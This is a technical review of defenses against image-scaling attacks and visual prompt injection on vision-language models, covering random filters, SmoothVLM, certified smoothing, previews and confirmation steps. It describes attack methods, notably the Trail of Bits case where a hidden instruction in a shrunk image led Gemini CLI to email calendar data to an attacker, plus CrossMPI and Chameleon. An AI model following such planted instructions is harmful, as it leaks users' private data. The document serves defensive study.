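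Xie and colleagues entered the defense in a 2017 competition at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference. They combined it with adversarial training, which means training a network on attack images, and averaged the predictions over 30 random patterns per image. Their entry scored 0.924 and came second among 107 defenses, while adversarial training alone scored 0.773 and came 56th. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) also records the second-place finish. However, every defense faced the same attack images, so none of the images targeted this defense in particular.

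Random enlargement cannot stop a scaling attack if a weak resizer has already shrunk the image to 299 pixels. The shrinking turns the payload into an ordinary picture, which remains visible after being moved or slightly enlarged. A defense against scaling attacks has to apply randomness before or during the shrinking.

### The random filter and the uniform kernel

The selective random filter, which Quiring and colleagues proposed as a faster alternative to their median filter, acts at the right point, before the resizer. It copies a random pixel from the same 2β × 2β window, again excluding the pixels the resizer will use.

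In tests, the random filter stopped the same ordinary attacks as the median filter, but it restored the correct prediction less often, for 88–98% of the attack images compared with at least 99.6% for the median filter. It did worse because random selection adds noise to the image.

The filter makes a separate choice for every pixel, unlike a shift of the whole grid. At β = 4, each of the 50,176 pixels in a 224 × 224 output has about 60 candidates under nearest-neighbor scaling, so an attacker can't get a complete payload through by luck, however often the system processes the image.

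Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz (2021), in *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks*, found a simple description of what the filter does on average. Let X be the source image, h the random filter and g the resizer. Then

E[g(h(X))] = X ⋆ kᵤ.

E stands for the average over the filter's random choices, ⋆ for sliding a kernel across the image, and kᵤ for a uniform kernel, which has equal weights. On average, random filtering followed by scaling is therefore the same as scaling with a uniform kernel, whichever kernel the resizer uses.

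The appendix of *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* derives this for a 3 × 3 pixel window. The filter can copy the central pixel into any of the nine positions, each with probability 1/9. The resizer then multiplies each position by its own weight. The central pixel's expected weight is 1/9 times the sum of the resizer's weights, which is 1/9 because those weights add up to 1. The result is the same whether the resizer puts all its weight on one position or spreads it evenly.

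The identity is exact for nearest-neighbor scaling with a filter that draws from the whole window. With a wider kernel, the average weights are equal in the middle of the window but taper off at its edges. The selective filter also differs slightly, because it gives no weight to the pixels it leaves out. Its average is a nearly uniform kernel with small gaps, and it covers four times the area of the kernel used in area scaling.

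Gao and colleagues tested whether an attacker who targets the full-size image could use the identity to hide an adversarial perturbation in the resizing step, and so succeed with a smaller visible change. This worked against OpenCV's bilinear scaling without a defense. They also circumvented four of the five scaling defenses they tested, but gained no advantage against the random filter. They again found no advantage in a test that gave the attacker full access to the model and shrank images from 672 to 224 pixels per side. The attacker also gained no advantage in the same kind of test against area scaling in OpenCV or bilinear scaling in Pillow. In all three cases the classifier remained vulnerable to ordinary adversarial perturbations, but the resizing step no longer made them stronger.

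This result holds even though an attacker can use expectation over transformation to average out the random filter, because the average is a uniform kernel, which has no heavily weighted pixels to exploit. The attacker can even calculate that average in advance, without querying the model. By contrast, averaging out random resizing and padding leaves an ordinary classifier, which is easy to attack.

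The filter's protection therefore comes from averaging, which area scaling does directly. In the earlier example of one altered pixel in a block of 16, a filter that picks a pixel at random from the whole block changes the output by 120 grey levels one time in 16 and otherwise leaves it unchanged, while area scaling always changes it by 7.5. The mean change is the same, but area scaling adds no noise, so the same image always produces the same output.

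Gao and colleagues recommend resizers that are robust by design over added filters. They acknowledge that switching resizers can require different libraries or even retraining the model. In that case, the random filter is still useful because it works in front of an existing resizer. Like the median filter, it also avoids the faint trace of the payload that area scaling leaves.

### Random masks and partial crops for VLMs

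A VLM can answer questions about an image with parts missing, so a defender can remove parts at random and compare the answers. *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models Against Patched Visual Prompt Injectors* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduces SmoothVLM, a defense based on this idea and designed for adversarial patches. In a patch attack, the attacker changes a small area of the image by any amount instead of changing the whole image slightly.

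They first compared three ways of disturbing the patch in 300 attack images, all of which had succeeded against the LLaVA-1.5 model. Setting random pixels to zero worked more consistently than swapping color channels or inserting random colors. With enough masked pixels, the ASR fell from 100% to about 5%. A defender usually doesn't know where the patch is, so SmoothVLM masks the whole image:

1. The software makes several copies of the image and sets a random share of the pixels in each copy to zero.
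2. The VLM answers the user's question separately for each copy.
3. A second language model judges whether each answer matches the attacker's goal.
4. The software takes a majority vote and returns one of the answers from the winning side.

Voting helps only if the attack fails on most copies. With five copies, the attacker must fool the model on at least three. If each masked copy has a 20% chance of producing the attacker's answer, the attacker wins the vote about 6% of the time. At 50%, voting makes no difference, and at 70%, the attacker wins 84% of the time, so voting makes the defense worse.

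SmoothVLM reduced the ASR to between 0% and 5% on LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT4, and recovered about 67–95% of the context of benign images. The third step is difficult in practice because Sun and colleagues define the judge as a model that compares each answer with the attacker's intended output, which a real defender does not know. A deployed version would need another way to group the answers, such as checking which ones agree.

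Sun and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew about the masking and optimized the patch over random masks. The ASR stayed extremely low because the optimization did not reach the level needed for a successful attack within 8,000 steps, or about 50 minutes on one high-end graphics processor. They argue that VLMs are harder to attack this way than classifiers because the attacker must control a whole sequence of words. The experiment shows only that this optimization failed within this number of steps, which is weaker evidence than a proof. Their probability guarantee assumes that masking disrupts the patch, an assumption they support with measurements.

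SmoothVLM should do little against a scaling attack if it masks pixels after the image is resized. By then the payload is an ordinary picture, and a picture of a wolf is still recognizable with a fifth of its pixels blacked out. The model would tend to give the same wrong answer for every masked copy, so the vote would return that answer.

Defense through partial-perception supervision (DPS) removes whole regions instead of scattered pixels. *A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack against Large Vision-Language Models with Image-Only Perturbation* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that makes three crops of the image, one from the center, one at random and one that adapts to the image. The VLM answers the question for each crop, then receives these answers in a correction prompt that asks for a final answer about the full image. The crop answers inform the final answer but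 don't decide it by vote, so the attacker's image still directly affects the result.

### Five defenses against one attack

Yang and colleagues compared how well these methods defend against a new attack, CrossMPI, which uses an adversarial perturbation to make a VLM carry out a task the user didn't request. In one test, the user asked whether any cutlery was visible, and the attacker wanted the model to name an animal instead. The attacker changed only the image, limiting the average change per pixel to 16 grey levels out of 255.

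They tested random resizing and padding with nearly the same settings as Xie and colleagues, then resized the images to the model's input size. They also tested random rotation by up to 15 degrees, JPEG compression at quality 75, SmoothVLM with five copies and 20% of pixels masked, and DPS. The attacker optimized the images on the source model, one version of MiniGPT4. The table gives the attack success rate on that model and the average over four others (a second version of MiniGPT4, InstructBLIP, BLIP-2 and BLIVA), calculated from the published results for three image collections.

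| Defense | MSCOCO: source model | MSCOCO: other four | ImageNet: source model | ImageNet: other four | TextVQA: source model | TextVQA: other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 92% | 100% | 88% | 100% | 67% |
| Random resizing and padding | 14% | 17% | 31% | 29% | 33% | 24% |
| Random rotation | 23% | 16% | 33% | 28% | 31% | 23% |
| JPEG compression | 13% | 9% | 17% | 18% | 21% | 17% |
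| SmoothVLM | 0% | 1% | 1% | 2% | 5% | 7% |
| DPS | 53% | 24% | 72% | 31% | 55% | 18% |

SmoothVLM gave the best protection in every column. It also remained effective when Yang and colleagues optimized the images on other models. Its worst result was an ASR of 11%, down from 100%, for images optimized and tested on InstructBLIP. DPS was much less consistent. On MSCOCO, it reduced the ASR on BLIP-2 from 96% to zero but only from 91% to 47% on BLIVA. This may be because CrossMPI concentrates its changes around the main subject of the image, which a crop is likely to keep.

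Yang and colleagues optimized each perturbation over the original image and five altered versions: scaled, rotated, adjusted in brightness, blurred and with added noise. This gave the attack images some resistance to resizing and rotation. The optimization did not include masking, cropping or JPEG compression, and they did not redesign the attack to beat any particular defense. SmoothVLM's lead may partly reflect this difference in which transformations the attack covered.

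JPEG compression did better than random resizing and random rotation in every column, although it involves no randomness. A fixed operation that removes fine detail can work better than a random one that preserves it if the attacker has not planned for the defense.

The comparison measures attack success but not how well the models answered questions about clean images under each defense. A defense that left a model unable to describe anything would also have an attack success rate close to zero. The reported rates rise in steps of about one percentage point, which suggests that each was calculated from roughly 100 images, although the paper gives a sample of 500 per collection. Small differences between the defenses may therefore be due to chance.

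## The case for certified smoothing

Random resizing did well in its first tests, then failed once attackers optimized over its patterns. In *TSS*, Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2020) describe this as a cycle in which researchers propose a defense, others break it with an adaptive attack, and a new defense follows. A failed attack shows only that one search method found no adversarial input, so a better method could still find one.

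The case for certification is that only a proof ends this cycle. A certificate proves that no change to the image below a stated size can alter the model's answer. It covers attacks that nobody has invented yet, and it holds even if the attacker knows the model, the defense and the noise settings. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) wanted such a guarantee for large image classifiers. Earlier methods calculated bounds layer by layer and did not scale to networks that could handle ImageNet. Randomized smoothing avoids this problem because its proof does not depend on the model's internals.

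### The theorem

Smoothing replaces a single answer with a vote, as SmoothVLM does. Software makes many copies of the image, adds random Gaussian noise to every color value in each copy, and returns the label that the classifier gives most often. For two possible labels, Cohen and colleagues proved that this majority label stays the same for every change to the image smaller than

R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

- **R** is the certified radius. To measure a change against it, square the change in each color value, add up the squares and take the square root. Color values run from 0 to 1.
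- **σ** is the noise level, the standard deviation of the added noise.
- **p** is the probability that the classifier gives the majority label for a noisy copy. It must exceed one half.
- **Φ⁻¹** is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. It gives the point on a standard bell curve below which a share p of the area lies, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) ≈ 2.33.

With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the certified radius R is 0.25 × 2.33, or about 0.58. A color image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 color values. A change of length 0.58 spread evenly over all of them shifts each one by 0.58/√150,528 = 0.0015, which is about 0.4 grey levels on the 0–255 scale. An attacker could instead put the whole change into a single color value and shift it by 148 levels.

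The proof looks for the classifier that would do worst. The noisy copies form a cloud around the original image, and changing the image by δ moves the whole cloud by δ. The only known fact is that a share p of the original cloud gets the majority label. The worst possible classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to δ, so that moving the cloud pushes as many copies as possible across it. Even then, the majority label keeps a vote share of

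Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ),

where ‖δ‖ is the length of the change and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution itself. In the example, a change of length 0.25 can reduce the share from 99% to 91% at worst, and a change of 0.50 can reduce it to 63%. The share reaches one half at 0.58. The bound is also tight, because if p is all that the defender knows, no larger radius is provable.

With more than two labels, the radius is (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)), where q is the runner-up's probability. In practice, Cohen and colleagues set q to its highest possible value, 1 − p, which gives the two-label formula.

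Nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network, so the software estimates it. In the main experiments, it used 100 noisy copies to pick a candidate label and another 100,000 to compute a lower confidence bound on p. Each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong. If the bound is not above one half, the software does not issue a certificate. At prediction time, it also abstains when the vote is too close to a tie, so an attacker can block the answer with a change slightly smaller than R.

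Cohen and colleagues trained classifiers on noisy images and certified 500 ImageNet photographs. The last column converts each radius to an equal change to every pixel of a 224 × 224 color image.

| Certified radius | Noise level σ | Photographs correctly labeled and certified | RMS change in grey levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 49% | 0.3 |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 37% | 0.7 |
| 2.0 | 1.00 | 19% | 1.3 |
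| 3.0 | 1.00 | 12% | 2.0 |

The paper's summary table lists σ = 0.50 for the radius of 2.0, but in its full results only σ = 1.00 reached that radius. Changing every color value by one grey level produces a change of length 1.5. These certificates therefore cover only changes far too small for a person to see, and extending them to larger changes requires more noise, which lowers accuracy.

### From labels to generated text

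The theorem counts votes for labels, but a VLM writes sentences. If every distinct sentence counted as its own label, "a dog on the grass" and "there is a dog on the grass" would split the vote, and almost no answer would reach a majority. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, solve this with an oracle classifier, usually another language model, which sorts the answers into a small number of groups. They describe three versions:

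- For content moderation, the oracle marks each answer as harmful or harmless.
- For a robot controlled by a VLM, the groups are the available commands, such as opening the gripper, and the oracle only corrects typing errors.
- For open questions, the oracle compares each new answer with the earlier ones and groups those that mean the same thing.

The software adds noise to the image, leaves the user's text unchanged, and counts votes by group. When answers come from a fixed list, a simpler rule can replace the oracle. *SafeMed-R1* (2025), for example, extracts the final answer from a medical VLM's response and uses it as the label.

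An oracle makes mistakes, so the share of votes it reports, q, may differ from the true share p. Seferis and colleagues assume two groups and an error rate ε below one half that is the same in both directions. Then

p = (q − ε)/(1 − 2ε).

If the oracle labels 90% of answers harmless and errs 5% of the time, the true share is 94%. Correcting for the oracle's errors raises the reported share q whenever q is above one half. A defender who doesn't know the error rate ε can therefore ignore it and still get a valid, slightly cautious radius.

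The assumption of equal error rates matters more than the limit of one half. Suppose that only 45% of the answers are harmless, and that the oracle labels one in five harmful answers as harmless but makes no other mistakes. It would label 45% + 0.2 × 55% = 56% of the answers as harmless, and the software would certify "harmless" although most answers are harmful. Moderation models may well err more in one direction than the other. Without any assumption about errors, the theorem still gives a weaker guarantee that the oracle's majority verdict will not change, whether or not it is right. This is because the theorem applies to any classifier, and the VLM and the oracle together form one.

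The number of noisy copies limits the radius even when all of them agree. A unanimous vote among n copies proves only that p is probably at least 0.001^(1/n), at the 99.9% confidence level that both groups of researchers used. The following limits come from putting that value into the theorem:

| Noisy copies | Largest possible radius | At σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.5σ | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 2.5σ | 1.2 |
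| 10,000 | 3.2σ | 1.6 |
| 100,000 | 3.8σ | 1.9 |

Each additional copy soon adds little to the certified radius, so slow models can run fewer copies without losing much of it. Seferis and colleagues derived a rule that n copies certify, on average, about 1 − 1.64z/√n of the full radius, where z is about 3.3 at this confidence level. The rule assumes that most images have a vote share of at least 0.7. It gives 46% for 100 copies, 83% for 1,000 and 95% for 10,000.

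They tested this on LLaVA 1.6, an open VLM, with Gemma 2 as the oracle and σ = 0.5. The prompts came from earlier research on jailbreaks, attacks that make a model comply with requests it should refuse. In that research, an adversarial perturbation of an unrelated image made the model answer requests such as how to rob a bank. With 10,000 copies, the average radius was similar to those for image classifiers. With 100 copies, it was about half as large, close to the rule's prediction, and certification took 2.8 seconds on four data-center processors.

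One of the four prompts shown in detail could not be certified because the model gave mostly harmful answers under noise. Smoothing preserves the majority behavior, so it cannot make an unsafe model safe. A "harmless" certificate also doesn't mean the answer is correct. If a hidden payload makes the model describe a sheep as a wolf, the answer still counts as harmless.

Jain and colleagues conclude that certification suits single perception components best, and that current guarantees largely don't cover instruction following. In *Feature-Space Smoothing*, Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026) certify one such component, the vision encoder. They criticize methods that reduce text to labels because every task needs its own reduction, so they smooth the encoder instead. Their method runs the encoder on the noisy copies and averages the resulting lists of numbers, called features. The guarantee is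 a lower bound on cosine similarity, which is 1 when two feature lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated.

The similarity stays at or above 0.5 for every change up to σ(Φ⁻¹(S) − Φ⁻¹(0.75)), where S measures how well the features withstand noise. If noisy and clean features have an average similarity of 0.9, S is 0.95, and σ = 0.25 gives a radius of 0.24. This bound can lead to a guarantee about the answer in tasks that compare features directly, such as matching images to captions, but not in text generation, because the proof doesn't limit how the language model responds to features that have moved that far.

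### Changes to the image and the text together

All the certificates so far hold only if the attacker leaves the prompt unchanged. Adding a separate certificate for the text would not protect against an attacker who changes both the image and the text, because each certificate holds only when the other input is unchanged. Two changes that are harmless separately may together change the result of the vote.

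Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026) certify an image and its text together in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*. Their software adds Gaussian noise to the image and randomly replaces some of the tokens, the units of text that a language model processes. They again base the proof on the worst possible classifier. For each noisy pair of image and text, they divide its likelihood under the attacked input by its likelihood under the original. The worst classifier gives the wrong verdict for the pairs where this ratio is highest. Because the image noise is continuous, a single threshold on the ratio describes the worst case exactly.

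One test of the method used LLaVA-Guard, a VLM that classifies content as safe or unsafe, and 400 examples in which the image and the text were each safe alone but unsafe together. The attacker wanted a "safe" verdict and could alter the image and append tokens to the prompt. Among the 100 examples that at least one method could certify, the average image radius was 3.76 with one appended token, compared with 3.99 for smoothing the image alone. The average text budget was 3.07 tokens.

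The image radii look much larger than those in the ImageNet table, but they come from a different voting rule. The system reports "unsafe" if the probability of an unsafe verdict exceeds τ = 4.6 × 10⁻⁵, which is about one noisy copy in 22,000. For the image alone, the radius is then

R = σ(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(τ)).

With a majority vote, τ is one half and the last term disappears. At σ = 1, one of the two noise levels tested, the low threshold alone adds 3.9 to the radius. The guarantee prevents an attacker from turning an unsafe verdict into a safe one, but not the reverse. It covers almost nothing when an attacker appends five or more tokens, and few written instructions are shorter than five tokens.

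### Reusing certificates

CLIP, a model that matches images with descriptions, classifies a picture by comparing it with phrases such as "a picture of a ship". Each new set of phrases creates a new classifier that needs its own certificate, so certification takes longer when users keep changing the phrases. *Fast Certification of Vision-Language Models Using Incremental Randomized Smoothing* (Nirala, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) reuses earlier results in three ways.

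Incremental smoothing runs the new phrases on 10,000 noisy copies and looks for an earlier set that gave nearly the same labels. If the two sets disagree on less than 1% of the copies, the software takes the old vote share and subtracts ζ, an upper bound on the disagreement:

R = σΦ⁻¹(p − ζ).

With the values from the first example and ζ = 0.01, the radius falls from 0.58 to 0.51. On one version of CLIP at σ = 0.25, only about 30% of the images had a close enough match, so the method saved little time. Its speed ranged from 0.94 to 3.27 times normal, depending on the model and the noise level.

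Storing the encoder's output for each noisy copy worked better. CLIP encodes the image separately from the phrases, so new phrases don't require encoding the image again. On the same version of CLIP, storing the outputs was about 46 times faster and gave identical certificates, but required 205 megabytes of storage per image. Replacing the stored outputs with a fitted normal distribution raised the speedup to about 137 times, but made the result an estimate instead of a proof. A VLM that generates text could also store its encoder outputs, but the language model would still have to generate an answer for every noisy copy.

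### Certificates against resizing, blur and rotation

A photograph rotated by a few degrees still looks like the same picture to a person, but most of its pixels have changed, so it lies far outside any radius in the tables above. Li, Rimanic and colleagues found that another such change, randomly altering brightness by up to 40%, reduced an ImageNet classifier's accuracy from 74.4% to 21.8%.

Transformation-specific smoothing uses the fact that a rotation has only one adjustable number, the angle. It randomizes the setting of the transformation instead of adding noise to the pixels, then takes a majority vote over the transformed copies. This works directly when two transformations in a row equal a single one with their settings added together. For example, a Gaussian blur with a squared radius of 2 followed by one with a squared radius of 3 equals a single blur with a squared radius of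 5. If the attacker blurs the image, the range of blurs in the vote shifts, and an argument like the one for pixel noise shows how far it can shift before the majority might change. Brightness changes and translations, which move the whole picture sideways or up and down, work in a similar way.

Two rotations of 15° give a slightly different image from one rotation of 30°, because each rotation has to calculate new pixels between the old ones. Resizing has the same problem. To handle this, the software rotates or resizes the image at many sample settings and certifies each result with ordinary pixel noise. It then calculates the largest possible difference between an image at any setting in the range and the nearest sample. If that difference is below the certified radius, the whole range is safe. With this method, Li, Rimanic and colleagues certified 30.4% of ImageNet photographs against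 any rotation of up to 30° in either direction.

A certificate against resizing covers an attacker who starts with an ordinary picture and can choose only the setting, such as the size. It doesn't cover scaling attacks, in which the attacker chooses the pixels and accepts whatever size the system uses. For example, a certificate for a photograph of sheep guarantees that the model will still recognize sheep in a smaller or larger version of that photograph. The guarantee doesn't apply to another file that looks like sheep at full size but in which every fourth pixel, taken together, forms a picture of a wolf.

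Smoothing has the same weakness as SmoothVLM's masking if it starts after a weak resizer has shrunk such a file. The system would then return "wolf" with a valid certificate.

### What a resizer does to the radius

Certificates usually apply to the image the model receives, but the attacker alters the uploaded image. Nirala and colleagues measured CLIP's certified radius after enlarging pictures from 32 × 32 to 224 × 224 pixels, and noted that the radius in the original picture is considerably smaller. If the resizer copies pixels, each altered source pixel becomes 49 altered pixels. The change is then √49 = 7 times as long, so a radius of R in the enlarged picture corresponds to R/7 in the original.

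Shrinking works in the opposite direction if the resizer averages. Let δ be the change to the uploaded image and Δ the resulting change to the shrunken one. With area scaling, the RMS size of Δ is never larger than that of δ, as the earlier arithmetic showed. The uploaded image has β² times as many color values, so in terms of length

‖Δ‖ ≤ ‖δ‖/β.

The answer is safe as long as ‖Δ‖ is below R, which is guaranteed if ‖δ‖ is below βR. With nearest-neighbor scaling, the attacker can put the whole change on the pixels that the resizer copies, so ‖Δ‖ equals ‖δ‖ and the radius in the uploaded image is only R. For other kernels whose windows don't overlap, the earlier formula for the smallest change gives a radius of R/√Σw², where w are the weights over the two-dimensional window.

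The table applies this to R = 0.58 on a 224 × 224 color image. As in the earlier example, the bilinear kernel gives four pixels equal weight. The RMS sizes are in grey levels.

| Scaling method | Radius in the upload | At β = 4 | RMS change at β = 4 | At β = 10 | RMS change at β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbor | R | 0.58 | 0.10 | 0.58 | 0.04 |
| Bilinear, k = 2 | 2R | 1.16 | 0.19 | 1.16 | 0.08 |
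| Area | βR | 2.33 | 0.38 | 5.82 | 0.38 |

Cohen and colleagues proved the area result for β = 2 differently. They added noise of 2σ to the large image and then averaged each 2 × 2 block, which leaves noise of σ in the small image and doubles the certified radius. The derivation above assumes that resizing is exact, but real resizers usually round each color value to a whole grey level, and rounding errors are large compared with a change of 0.4 levels. If the software adds the noise before shrinking the image, as they did, the theorem applies to the resizer and the model together as one classifier, so the certificate already accounts for rounding.

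### The distance to a payload

In the earlier example, a payload raised every output pixel by 120 grey levels. On a 224 × 224 color image, that is a change of length 183, about 300 times the radius of 0.58. Area scaling does not change this ratio. At β = 4, it quadruples both the radius in the upload and the length of the smallest change that delivers the payload.

Faint lettering is closer to the certified radius but still outside it. The earlier example of text that covers 5% of the image and differs from the background by 20 grey levels has a length of 6.8, which is 12 times the radius of 0.58. Certifying against it with 100,000 copies would require a noise level of at least 1.8, almost twice the full range from black to white. At the same contrast, that radius covers about 18 altered pixels, roughly one small letter. The largest radius in the ImageNet table, 3.0, covers about 490 pixels,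 possibly enough for a short phrase. However, the noise at that setting is about 13 times as strong as the lettering, so it would also drown out genuine faint text.

Many adversarial perturbations are also too large. Yang and colleagues capped CrossMPI's average change at 16 grey levels, and a perturbation at that limit would have a length of about 24 on an image of this size.

More noise or a better proof could extend the certified radius for small perturbations, but no useful certificate can cover a payload that is a different picture. Suppose a smoothed model correctly answers "sheep" for the original image and "wolf" for a real picture of a wolf. The model has to give the same answer throughout the certified region around the original, so that region cannot contain the wolf picture. After a successful scaling attack, the shrunken image is that wolf picture, so it falls outside the certified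 region.

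## The case for defending outside the filter: previews, consistency checks and limits on actions

Filters, random transformations and certificates all let some payloads through. Some security researchers therefore limit which images a service accepts, show users what the model receives, and restrict what the model can do after reading an instruction, without relying on the resizer at all. Others add a detector that compares several versions of an image and rejects the image if they are inconsistent.

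### Attacks on deployed products

The best-known argument for this approach is *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*, which the security firm Trail of Bits released in August 2025. Its attacks worked on Google's Vertex AI Studio, Gemini's website and programming interface, Google Assistant on an Android phone, and Gemini CLI, a command-line tool that lets Gemini models use other software. They also worked on Genspark, another company's AI agent.

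In the most serious case, the researchers connected Gemini CLI to Zapier, a service that lets a model take actions in other apps. A user gave the tool an image that looked harmless but showed written instructions when shrunk. Gemini CLI did not preview the shrunken version, so the user could not see the instructions. The model followed them and used Zapier to email the user's Google Calendar data to the attacker.

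This theft depended on a setting as well as the image. Zapier's default configuration for Gemini CLI turned on an option called "trust", which made the tool run every Zapier action without asking the user. With the option off, the user could have refused the action.

The researchers first had to find out how each product shrank images. They used test patterns such as checkerboards and concentric circles, because each resizer distorts them differently. The distortions usually revealed both the scaling method and the library, which supports the earlier finding that keeping the method secret gives little protection.

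Trail of Bits also released Anamorpher, an open-source tool that creates and displays attack images for nearest-neighbor, bilinear and bicubic scaling. Its bicubic attack hides text in the dark areas of a picture. Shrinking the image turns the background of those areas red while the letters stay black, so the text becomes readable.

The demonstrations prove that deployed products were vulnerable, but not how reliable the attacks were, because the firm didn't report success rates or how many images it tried.

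### The dispute over choosing a safer resizer

Trail of Bits accepts that some scaling methods are more vulnerable than others, but rejects searching for the "least vulnerable" one as a defense. It argues that attacks are not limited to the three methods Anamorpher covers, and notes that libraries implement the same method differently. Trail of Bits tested different things from the 2020 study that found wide, even kernels resist scaling attacks, which may explain why their conclusions seem to conflict.

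| | Quiring and colleagues (2020) | Trail of Bits (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Target | An image classifier with known resizers | Deployed AI products whose resizers the firm had to identify |
| Payload | Photographs | Written instructions |
| Scaling methods | Included area scaling and Pillow's wide kernels | Nearest-neighbor, bilinear and bicubic |
| Attacks designed around a robust resizer | Yes | None reported |
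| Measure of success | Classifier labels, image similarity and human participants | Working demonstrations |

Trail of Bits does not say which resizer each product used. Its worked example attacks OpenCV's fixed-width bicubic kernel, so it does not apply to Pillow's wider kernel. The firm's published results do not contradict the finding that area scaling makes a hidden picture visible at full size.

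Because libraries differ, developers have reason to check which kernel a system really uses, but they can still choose a good one. The firm's conclusion is stronger for developers who can't make that choice. Someone who builds an application on a company's programming interface has no control over resizing on the company's servers, and the company can change it without notice. Even when a developer controls the whole system, area scaling doesn't protect against instructions that are readable at every size. A good resizer is worth having because it makes attacks much harder, but it is a poor choice as the only defense for a model that can send email.

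### An attack that may not depend on aliasing

*Chameleon*, the December 2025 attack on Gemini 2.5 Flash, worked about equally well with all three scaling methods tested. This result could also support the view that the resizer makes no difference. Zeeshan and Satti conclude that the attack exploits something the methods have in common.

Another explanation is that the attack doesn't exploit resizing. The search starts with faint random noise and changes it step by step to raise a score, which is higher when the attack succeeds, the model answers confidently and the visible change is small. Nothing in the score requires the payload to appear only after shrinking, so the search could also produce an ordinary adversarial perturbation, which would work about equally well with any resizer. The researchers would have had to test the same images without shrinking them to tell which kind of attack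 they had found, and they report no such test.

The success rates are also uncertain:

- The abstract gives an ASR of 84.5% "across varying scaling factors", while the results section gives 87% and 91% for the two search methods and no breakdown by scaling factor.
- The abstract compares this with 32.1% for attacks that don't adapt to the model's responses, but the results section has no data on such attacks.
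- The reported success rates are identical to the rates at which the model gave an unintended answer. Some successes may therefore be ordinary mistakes and not cases in which the model followed a hidden instruction.
- One search method needed 23.4 rounds on average but only about 12.5 requests to the model, although the published procedure makes a request in every round.

The 100 trials per search method also reused the same 20 pictures. Zeeshan and Satti call the changes imperceptible, but the average distances they report correspond to a PSNR of about 21 dB for one method and 23 dB for the other. Both values fall between the 2020 study's thresholds for a strong match (25 dB) and a failed attack (15 dB). The largest change corresponds to about 13 dB, which is below both thresholds.

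*Chameleon* is thus evidence that repeated queries can find images that mislead Gemini 2.5 Flash. It's weak evidence about scaling attacks, and it can't show whether a better resizer would have stopped this attack.

### Upload limits and previews

Trail of Bits' simplest advice is to stop shrinking images and limit upload dimensions instead. If the service accepts only images that the model can process at their original size, β is 1 and a scaling attack has no resizing step to exploit. The OpenAI and Anthropic settings that reject oversized images already come close to this.

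With an upload limit, oversized images such as phone photographs have to be shrunk before they are sent. Users who shrink an image themselves can check the result before uploading it. If the application shrinks it for them without showing the result, the original problem returns in the application's own image library.

If a service has to transform images, the firm recommends always showing users the version the model receives, including in command-line tools and programming interfaces. During the tests, Vertex AI Studio instead displayed the full-size image while the model received the smaller one.

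A preview has to show the exact pixels that the model receives. An ordinary thumbnail isn't enough, because the browser may shrink the image with a different resizer, which would miss the altered pixels and show the harmless picture. For a tiled system, the preview also has to include the small copy of the whole image, since that copy is shrunk the most.

Previews work against scaling attacks because the payload is visible in the shrunken image, and they should help against scale-dependent images for the same reason. They do little against adversarial perturbations, because a perturbed image can look ordinary at every size. Previews also need a person to look at them, and nobody is looking when an agent opens hundreds of web pages on its own or a program labels images overnight.

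### Limits on what the model can do

Trail of Bits considers limits on actions the strongest defense. Text in an image should not be able to start a sensitive action, such as sending data, unless the user explicitly confirms it. This rule also covers visible instructions and adversarial perturbations, because it does not depend on how the instruction reached the model.

Models often read an instruction without acting on it. In the web-page test by Zhao and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash reported the hidden instruction in 68% of cases and GPT-4o in 30%, but each took a related action in only about 4%. That rate is still too high for an agent with access to private data, because an attacker can put the same image on many pages.

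Developers can try to lower that rate with a system prompt that tells the model to treat images as data, not as commands. *Repeat-After-Me* (2026) tested such a prompt against an attack that writes text into images and adapts it to the model's responses. The attack's success rate fell from 85% to 14% on Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 47% to 11% on Claude Opus 4.7, but only from 47% to 36% on GPT-5.5. A warning in the prompt is easy to add and often helps, but it works only if the model follows it. A confirmation step is part of the surrounding software, so it works even when the model follows the hidden instruction.

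#### What has changed since the calendar attack

SecurityWeek's news report on the findings, *AI Systems Vulnerable to Prompt Injection via Image Scaling Attack*, includes no response from Google or the other companies, but later documentation shows safer settings for the connection that the calendar attack used.

According to Gemini CLI's current documentation, the "trust" option is off by default, and users should turn it on only for servers (programs that give the model access to outside tools) they completely control. When the option is off, the user can allow an action once, always allow that tool, always allow every tool on that server, or cancel.

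Zapier's 2026 setup command for Gemini CLI no longer turns the option on, so a user who follows the instructions gets confirmation requests. The instructions don't mention the attack, and the reason for the change is unclear. By October 2026, Zapier had replaced the instructions with a guide to Antigravity, another Google tool. These changes concern permissions and don't show whether Google changed how its products shrink images.

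Two further settings limit the damage without asking the user anything. *Trusted Folders* describes a mode in which Gemini CLI doesn't connect to outside servers while working in a folder the user has not marked as trusted. Users can also remove individual tools from a server. One example in Gemini CLI's documentation removes the Gmail sending tool from a set of Google Workspace tools. If every sending tool were removed, a hidden instruction could still make the model read the calendar, but the model would have no direct way to email the contents to anyone.

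#### Where confirmation fails

Confirmation requests protect only users who read them. A person who approves dozens of routine actions a day may approve a harmful one out of habit, or choose "always allow this server" to stop the interruptions. That choice has the same effect as the setting that made the calendar theft possible.

Users do feel pressure to bypass approval prompts, though the evidence here is anecdotal. In a thread on Google's developer forum, *How to auto-approve specific local MCP tools (bypass “Accept” prompt) in Antigravity?*, one user complained that having to approve every log entry the tool wrote made unattended work impossible. It is reasonable to approve log entries on the user's own computer in advance, but not the sending of data to a new address, so a sensible design asks for approval only for the second kind of action.

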